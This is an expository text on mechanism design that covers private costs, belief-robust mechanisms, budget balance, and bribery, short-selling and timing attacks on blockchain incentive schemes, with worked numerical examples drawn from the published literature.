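A designer can be right about how participants reason and still be wrong about their payoffs. The inequality that defines incentive compatibility includes a payoff for every participant, and the designer has to supply those values. But often only the participants know their own costs, and they sometimes receive money from people outside the protocol.

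### Private costs

In the ten-participant example, suppose following the protocol costs 2 instead of 1 and everyone knows this. The reward is still 3, the record still needs eight followers, and the funder pays only those who follow. If all ten follow, each nets 1. Anyone who stopped would get 0, so "everyone follows" is an equilibrium.

Now suppose that each of the ten participants has a different cost, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 4, so the average is still 2. They all know this distribution, but each sees only their own cost.

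Nobody with a cost above 3 will follow, because the reward would not cover it even if the record were certain to work. One participant in four has such a cost. The others can work this out, so they expect any given participant to follow with a probability of at most 75%. The chance that at least seven of the other nine follow is then at most 60%, and a 60% chance of getting 3 is worth 1.80. Anyone with a cost above 1.80 therefore stays out too, which leaves 45% of participants, and the same reasoning applies to them.

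| Highest chance that each of the others follows | Chance that at least seven of the nine follow | Highest cost worth paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 3.00 |
| 75% | 60% | 1.80 |
| 45% | 5% | 0.15 |
| 4% | less than one in 100 million | practically 0 |

Following unravels until nobody follows, although about 53% of the time at least eight of the ten have costs below 3 and could have run the record at a profit. They stay out because none of them can tell when this is the case. In the earlier example of an ex post equilibrium, costs ranged only from 0.5 to 2, so the reward covered every possible cost and the unravelling never started.

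The funder can stop it by raising the reward to 4. Following is then a best response at any cost in the range, provided the others follow. A funder who knows how the costs are spread can offer a little less. At a reward of 3.80, there is an equilibrium in which everyone with a cost up to about 3.72 follows. In this equilibrium, 93% of participants follow, the record works 97% of the time, and the funder pays about 35 on average instead of 40.

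The saving depends on the funder being right about the spread of costs. If costs actually range from 0 to 4.10 and the participants know it, a reward of 3.80 leads to the same unravelling, and nobody follows. With a reward of 4, about 97% of them could still follow.

### Beliefs the designer has to know

Bayesian incentive compatibility requires only that playing one's part is best on average over the others' private information. To calculate that average, designers usually assume that everyone, including themselves, knows the same probability distribution.

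Myerson's plan for selling an object shows that incentive compatibility can depend on what each side believes about the other's private value. The plan is incentive compatible because each side considers the other's two possible values equally likely. Suppose a seller to whom the object is worth nothing thinks there is a 60% chance that the buyer values it at $100. Reporting honestly gives the seller $16.67 from a low-value buyer and $50 from a high-value one, or $36.67 on average. Claiming that the object is worth $80 gives the seller nothing from a low-value buyer and $66.67 from a high-value one, or $40 on average. The seller therefore lies, and would do so even if they thought the chance was 51%.

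In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson criticised game theorists for assuming too much common knowledge, such as one player's exact probabilities for another's preferences. He argued that the theory would become useful in practice only by relying on less common knowledge. Bergemann and Morris (2005) took up this criticism in *Robust Mechanism Design* and asked what a designer must do for a mechanism to work whatever participants believe about one another, including about one another's beliefs.

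If a plan is ex post incentive compatible, playing one's part is best in every possible case, so it is also best on average, whatever probabilities a participant attaches to the cases. Bergemann and Morris proved that, in a class of problems they call separable, requiring a plan to work whatever participants believe is equivalent to requiring ex post incentive compatibility. One example is a designer who wants one particular outcome for each combination of private information. A participant might be certain about the others' information, and the plan then has to work in that single case. Since anyone might be certain of any case, the plan has to work in all of them.

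A setting is also separable when the designer can use any payments and each participant's payoff is the value of the outcome plus any money received or minus any money paid. The equivalence can fail if the payments must add up to zero. The designer may then accept any of several sets of payments and use different ones for participants with different beliefs, so a plan can work for all beliefs without being ex post incentive compatible.

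### What robustness costs

The mediator in Myerson's example can make honesty an ex post equilibrium by recommending fewer sales. When only one party is eager to trade, the sale goes ahead five times out of eight instead of five times out of six, still at a price that gives the eager party $20. Two eager parties always trade at $50, as before. Against a high-value buyer, a seller with a value of $0 gets $50 by being honest and expects the same from lying (five-eighths of $80). Against a low-value buyer, the seller expects $12.50 from honesty and nothing from lying. So the seller's beliefs no longer matter, and the mediator no longer has to keep the reports secret.

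However, the plan prevents a beneficial sale three times in sixteen, compared with one time in twelve under the original plan. No ex post plan can do better here unless the mediator adds money or forces someone into a losing trade. When the eager seller and the eager buyer meet, they have $100 to share, and each must get at least as much as they could by lying. Lying would get each of them $80 times the chance of a sale when the other party is the only eager one, so those two chances can add up to at most 1.25.

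Robust schemes can also run short of money, as Clarke and Groves's rule did when three people's payments left $60 of a $90 bridge uncovered. Miller and colleagues (2007) recount that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found Bayesian payments that balance exactly if participants' beliefs about one another meet a certain condition. When private values are independent, the scheme charges each person for the average effect of their report on the others, instead of its actual effect. The charge then does not depend on what the others report, so the scheme can give them the money without giving them a reason to lie. Someone whose beliefs differ from the ones used to calculate the average may still gain by lying.

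Kosenok and Severinov (2008) identified two conditions on the distribution of private information. A Bayesian scheme can balance its budget and make everyone willing to take part, for every decision rule that produces a gain on average, if and only if both conditions hold. One of them, due to Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, fails when people's values are independent, as Myerson and Satterthwaite assume in their impossibility theorem for buyers and sellers.

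When people's values are related, for example when those with high values usually face others with high values, a designer can use side bets. The designer attaches to each report a bet on what the others will report. On average, an honest person breaks even on the bet and a liar loses. If the relation is weak, the bets have to be large, and a small error in the assumed probabilities can make honest people lose heavily. These schemes can achieve more than ex post schemes, but they require the kind of detailed knowledge that Wilson doubted anyone has.

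### A bribe that costs nothing

In all these examples, participants' payoffs came from the scheme and from their own costs and values. An outsider can also change these payoffs by offering a bribe.

A blockchain has no direct access to facts about the world, such as who won an election. One proposal, SchellingCoin, was to let users vote on such facts and reward those who vote with the majority. The truth is a natural focal point, so each voter expects the others to report it and has a reason to do the same. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a way to corrupt such a vote and credits the attack to Andrew Miller.

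Suppose eleven people vote between A, which is true, and B, which is false. Anyone who votes with the majority earns 10, and the others earn nothing. A briber promises that if A wins, he will pay 11 to everyone who voted B.

| | A wins | B wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote A | 10 | 0 |
| Vote B | 0 from the vote + 11 from the briber | 10 |

Voting B is now better whichever side wins, unless the other ten voters are evenly split. One vote then decides the result, and either choice earns 10. If everyone votes B, B wins and the briber pays nothing.

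The bribe works even on voters who are sure it will fail, because the briber bears the risk of failure. Without the bribe, a voter who thinks A will probably win should vote A, but with it even a voter who is certain A will win should vote B, because that earns 11 instead of 10.

The tie allows equilibria in which some people vote A, even though Buterin calls voting B a dominant strategy. If six people vote A and five vote B, A wins, and the A voters earn 10 each and the B voters 11. An A voter who switched would make B win and still earn 10, and a B voter who switched would earn 10 instead of 11, so nobody gains by switching. The briber has to pay 55, and the group earns 115 in total instead of the 110 it would earn if everyone voted B. But each A voter has to be sure that the other ten will split five to five, because any chance of a different split makes B the better vote.

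Buterin considers a similar defence, in which voters agree to choose at random, for example A with 60% probability and B with 40%. It fails for the same reason. When the others vote at random, they may not split exactly five to five, so each voter does better by always voting B.

Deposits make the attack harder. Suppose voters on the losing side forfeit 1,000. The briber must then promise more than 1,010 to anyone who votes B when A wins. At most five of the eleven voters can be on the losing side, so the briber has to convince them all that it could pay about 5,055 instead of 55. It still pays nothing if the attack succeeds. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with a scheme like this in which losers forfeit more when the vote is closer, and suggests that users might be willing to assume no attacker has that much money.

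Bitcoin miners are in a similar position to the voters, since they earn a reward only if their block is on the winning branch. In Buterin's example, the reward is 25 bitcoins. An attacker spends some coins, starts a rival branch that omits the payment, and promises 25.01 bitcoins for each block on that branch if it loses. Every miner then does better on the attacker's branch, so that branch wins and the attacker owes nothing. Mining requires no deposits, so an attacker who wants to replace six blocks has to guarantee only about 150 bitcoins, however much the miners' equipment is worth.

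Buterin noted that Bitcoin had survived despite this, and suggested that enough miners might be altruistic to make attackers doubt they would succeed. He added that if designers may rely on altruism, much simpler systems are safe too. Self-interest might also protect Bitcoin, since miners who help rewrite the record may reduce the value of the coins they earn. Buterin's payoff tables don't include this possible loss.

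### Counter-incentives

Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, include the fall in value in their analysis of proof-of-stake systems. Suppose each of ten validators holds coins worth 100. An attack succeeds if at least four of them sign two conflicting blocks, and it then cuts the coins' value by 60%. A briber offers each validator 10 for signing both blocks, whether or not the attack succeeds. The last column of the table covers validators who have also locked up a deposit worth 20, which they forfeit if they sign both blocks.

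| How many of the other nine double-sign | Take the bribe | Refuse, no deposit | Refuse, with a deposit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | 110 | 100 | 120 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 120 |
| 4 to 9 | 50 | 40 | 48 |

Without deposits, "everyone refuses" is not an equilibrium, because a single validator can take the bribe without causing any harm. "Everyone takes the bribe" is an equilibrium, because no validator can then prevent the attack alone and refusing would only lose the 10. All ten end up with 50, although each had 100 before the briber arrived. There are also equilibria in which exactly three validators take the bribe and the attack fails, since none of the other seven wants to be the fourth.

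If the briber pays only when the attack succeeds, a validator who double-signs alone gets nothing for it. Everyone refusing the bribe is then an equilibrium again, though everyone accepting it remains one too.

With deposits, everyone refusing is an equilibrium even if the briber pays for the act itself. Karakostas and colleagues proved that, when no single validator can carry out the attack, this holds if and only if no bribe is more than negligibly larger than the deposit its recipient would forfeit. But everyone taking part is still an equilibrium too, because once the attack is certain, the deposit is worth only 8 and the bribe is worth 10. The more damage the attack does, the smaller the bribe needed to sustain this bad equilibrium. If the attack wiped out 90% of the coins' value, the deposit would be worth 2 and a bribe of 3 would be enough. If it destroyed the currency completely,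 any bribe would do.

These results assume that the briber's budget is limited. Without deposits, a briber who could offer four validators more than 60 each would make double signing their best choice whatever the others did. With deposits, if the whole budget is less than about a third of the deposits' value, there is always an equilibrium in which the attack fails. Karakostas and colleagues calculated this limit for several systems in January 2024. It was $21.5 billion for Ethereum and $30 million for Polkadot.

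Penalties of this kind require proof. Double signing leaves two signatures as evidence, but a validator who omits someone's transaction can claim never to have received it. Chung and Liu-Zhang showed that a large enough coalition may also be able to keep the penalty from taking effect.

### Betting against the system

A participant can create an outside payoff without a briber by betting that the system will fail. In *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, Ford and Böhme (2019) use this possibility to argue, from three assumptions, that designers of open systems should never rely on participants being rational.

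1. Anyone can join the system under an anonymous identity, so the police cannot be expected to find and punish an attacker.
2. The system does not control most of the world's wealth, so outsiders can raise as much money as the whole system is worth, at least for a while.
3. The system actually depends on participants being rational. There is something that would break it, or make a failure noticeably more likely, and the designer assumes that nobody will do it because it loses money.

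They add that there is an outside market where people can bet against the system. They do not count this as a separate assumption, because an attacker with enough money could set one up.

The attacker first joins the system and behaves normally. It then borrows some of the system's coins and sells them, planning to buy them back at a lower price. Once this bet is large enough, the attacker breaks the system. Suppose the attack costs $5 million and halves the price of the coins. If the attacker has borrowed and sold coins worth $20 million, it can buy them back for $10 million and make a net profit of $5 million. If the attack has only a 60% chance of working, and the price stays the same when it fails, the attacker still makes $1 million on average.

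Within the system, the attacker seems to be deliberately losing money, which the designer assumed nobody would do, but it is maximising its payoff once the bet is included. Ford and Böhme conclude that in an open system a rational participant may do anything a Byzantine one may do. A designer should therefore either protect the system against arbitrary behaviour or restrict it to people whom a court can identify and punish.

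Kroll, Davey and Felten had already described a similar attack in 2013. They called it a Goldfinger attack, after the James Bond villain who plans to contaminate the gold in Fort Knox so that his own gold becomes more valuable. Ford and Böhme treat this and several other attacks as special cases of their argument. They also compare the attacker to investors who bought credit default swaps before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. These contracts pay out when a borrower defaults, and the investors both contributed to the crisis and profited from it.

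Ford and Böhme describe the argument as a rough, informal sketch. They say it does not apply to closed groups bound by contracts, or to a national currency whose users have to prove their identity. It also does not apply under what they call "weak rationality", where people need rewards only as a reason to join and then behave honestly once they have a stake. Weak rationality amounts to assuming that most participants are honest.

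The argument also holds only if the bet earns more than the attack costs, which the three assumptions do not guarantee. Ford and Böhme expect that people who trust the system will take the other side of the bet if the attacker builds it up gradually. But a large bet tends to move the price, and traders who know about this kind of attack may demand better terms or refuse. On January 2024 figures, creating two conflicting Ethereum blocks could have cost the signers $21.5 billion in deposits. On this argument, security therefore depends on how much people can bet against a system compared with the cost of breaking it. Ford and Böhme partly accept this when they note that such markets grow along with the system, so a system may be safe only while it is small.

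Protecting against arbitrary behaviour does not fully solve the problem either. Ford and Böhme acknowledge that no system seems able to survive if all its participants are Byzantine, so designers have to assume a limit on how many are. In an open system, an attacker with enough money and a large enough bet may be able to exceed that limit.

*A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition of security that partly addresses this problem. Under this definition, a protocol is secure only if its participants cannot expect to gain more when it runs alongside other protocols than when it runs alone. In one of the paper's examples, Bob can claim a payment from Alice within 144 blocks, or about a day in Bitcoin, after which she can take the money back. The arrangement works on its own, because Bob has good reason to claim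 in time. But Alice can offer miners a large fee for processing her refund, and they can collect that fee only if they leave out Bob's claim until the deadline has passed.

The protection comes from short-sighted miners, who always take the best fee available now. Avarikioti and colleagues estimate that such miners have 2% of Bitcoin's computing power, and find that Bob's claim is then safe if Alice's bribe is less than 36 times the fee he offers. A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. The chance that short-sighted miners find none of the next 143 blocks is $0.98^{143}$, or about 5.6%. If that happens, even a miner with half of all the computing power has only a 50% chance of finding the block that earns the bribe. Its overall chance is about 2.8%, so giving up Bob's fee now is worthwhile only if the bribe is at least about 36 times as large.

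This analysis assumes that people want to maximise their holdings of cryptocurrency. The framework allows for other payoffs, but the designer would have to specify them and would not know what outside bets an anonymous attacker had made.

### The reward for honesty and the gain from attack

In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2024) combines two conditions to work out how much an open system must pay its participants to be safe from an attack that would earn the attacker a given amount.

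Anyone can become a miner, so people keep joining until mining is no longer profitable. The miners' total spending per block therefore equals the reward per block, $p$. An attacker who wants to rewrite the record needs more computing power than all the honest miners together. Suppose that this takes as much work as the honest miners do in $k$ blocks. The attack then costs $kp$. If it would bring in $V$, it does not pay as long as

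$$kp > V, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{V}{k}.$$

Budish puts the average reward for a Bitcoin block in recent years at about $250,000, or $36 million a day. If $k$ is 10, an attack costs $2.5 million. To deter someone who could gain $V$ = $1 billion, the reward would have to be $100 million per block, or $14.4 billion a day. The system would have to pay this all the time, whether or not anyone was planning an attack, and the amount would double if $V$ doubled.

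A bank does not have to pay for its security in this way. It can hire only a few guards because the police will send reinforcements and the courts will punish robbers, and the same police and courts protect many banks at once. The prospect of losing future profits deters a business from cheating its regular customers. Competition among miners removes such profits, so miners have none to lose.

An attack might cost even less than $kp$. Once the attacker's branch becomes the accepted chain, the attacker collects its block rewards. Budish proved that these rewards cover the full cost of the attack if the attacker mines as efficiently as everyone else, the difficulty does not change, and the attack does not reduce the value of the currency. He considers these conditions unrealistic, but the result shows that an attacker does not necessarily lose as much as honest miners spend.

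Budish suggests that nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin in this way because its miners use specialised machines that are worth little for anything else. If an attack destroyed confidence in the currency, the attacker would lose the value of the machines as well as the cost of running them for a few hours. He estimates that this makes an attack a thousand to ten thousand times more expensive. But the protection works only if an attack would make the currency collapse, and that possibility makes the currency a target for sabotage.

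The potential loss on mining machines might not deter an attacker who has bet against the currency. If an attack reduces the value of both the coins and the machines by a fraction $d$, an attacker with machines worth $K$ loses $dK$ on them, but gains $dS$ if they borrowed and sold coins worth $S$ beforehand. Ignoring the running cost, the attack is profitable whenever $S$ is greater than $K$, whatever the size of $d$, so even the miner with the most to lose from a collapse can profit from it by making a large enough bet.

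A designer can choose $p$ but not $V$, which depends on how much people use the system and on what they can bet elsewhere. A protocol can therefore stop being incentive compatible even if its rules stay the same.

### Block proposers who wait

Some outside payoffs give participants a reason to depart from the protocol without attacking anything. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds and chooses one validator in advance to propose each block. The proposer should publish it at the start of the 12 seconds. Other validators have 4 seconds to receive it and vote for it, and the block needs votes from about two thirds of them. Proposers earn a fixed reward and transaction fees. They can also profit from how they order people's trades, for instance by buying just before a large purchase raises the price.

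Rasheed, Desai and Gujar (2026), in *Let Leaders Play Games*, analyse proposers who wait before publishing, in order to collect more fees and trading profits. Delays of 2.5 to 3 seconds occur in practice. If a proposer collects 1 every second, publishing on time yields 12 and waiting 3 seconds yields 15. Waiting therefore pays if the block still has more than an 80% chance of getting enough votes. (This ignores the fixed reward, as Rasheed and colleagues do. A proposer whose block fails loses that as well, so the true break-even chance is higher.)

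The extra 3 comes from the next proposer, who has less time to collect fees. If all proposers wait 3 seconds, each again collects 12, but voters have only 1 second left to receive each block. Moving the voting deadline back by 3 seconds would not help, because proposers could then wait even longer.

The voters have no reason to stop this. They cannot tell whether a block is late because its proposer waited or because the network was slow. Each voter also earns a reward only if it votes with the majority, so when the others accept late blocks, its best response is to accept them too.

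Rasheed and colleagues propose choosing two competing proposers for each block. Voters report which block reached them first, and the proposers' rewards depend on how quickly their blocks spread. If both have equally fast connections, it is a Nash equilibrium for neither to wait. If one has a faster connection, that proposer waits only when the other's block would typically arrive so close to the deadline that there is hardly any competition.

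The equilibrium does not cover two proposers who agree to wait together. A company that ran 30% of the validators would hold both proposer positions for about 9% of blocks and would have no competitor for those blocks.
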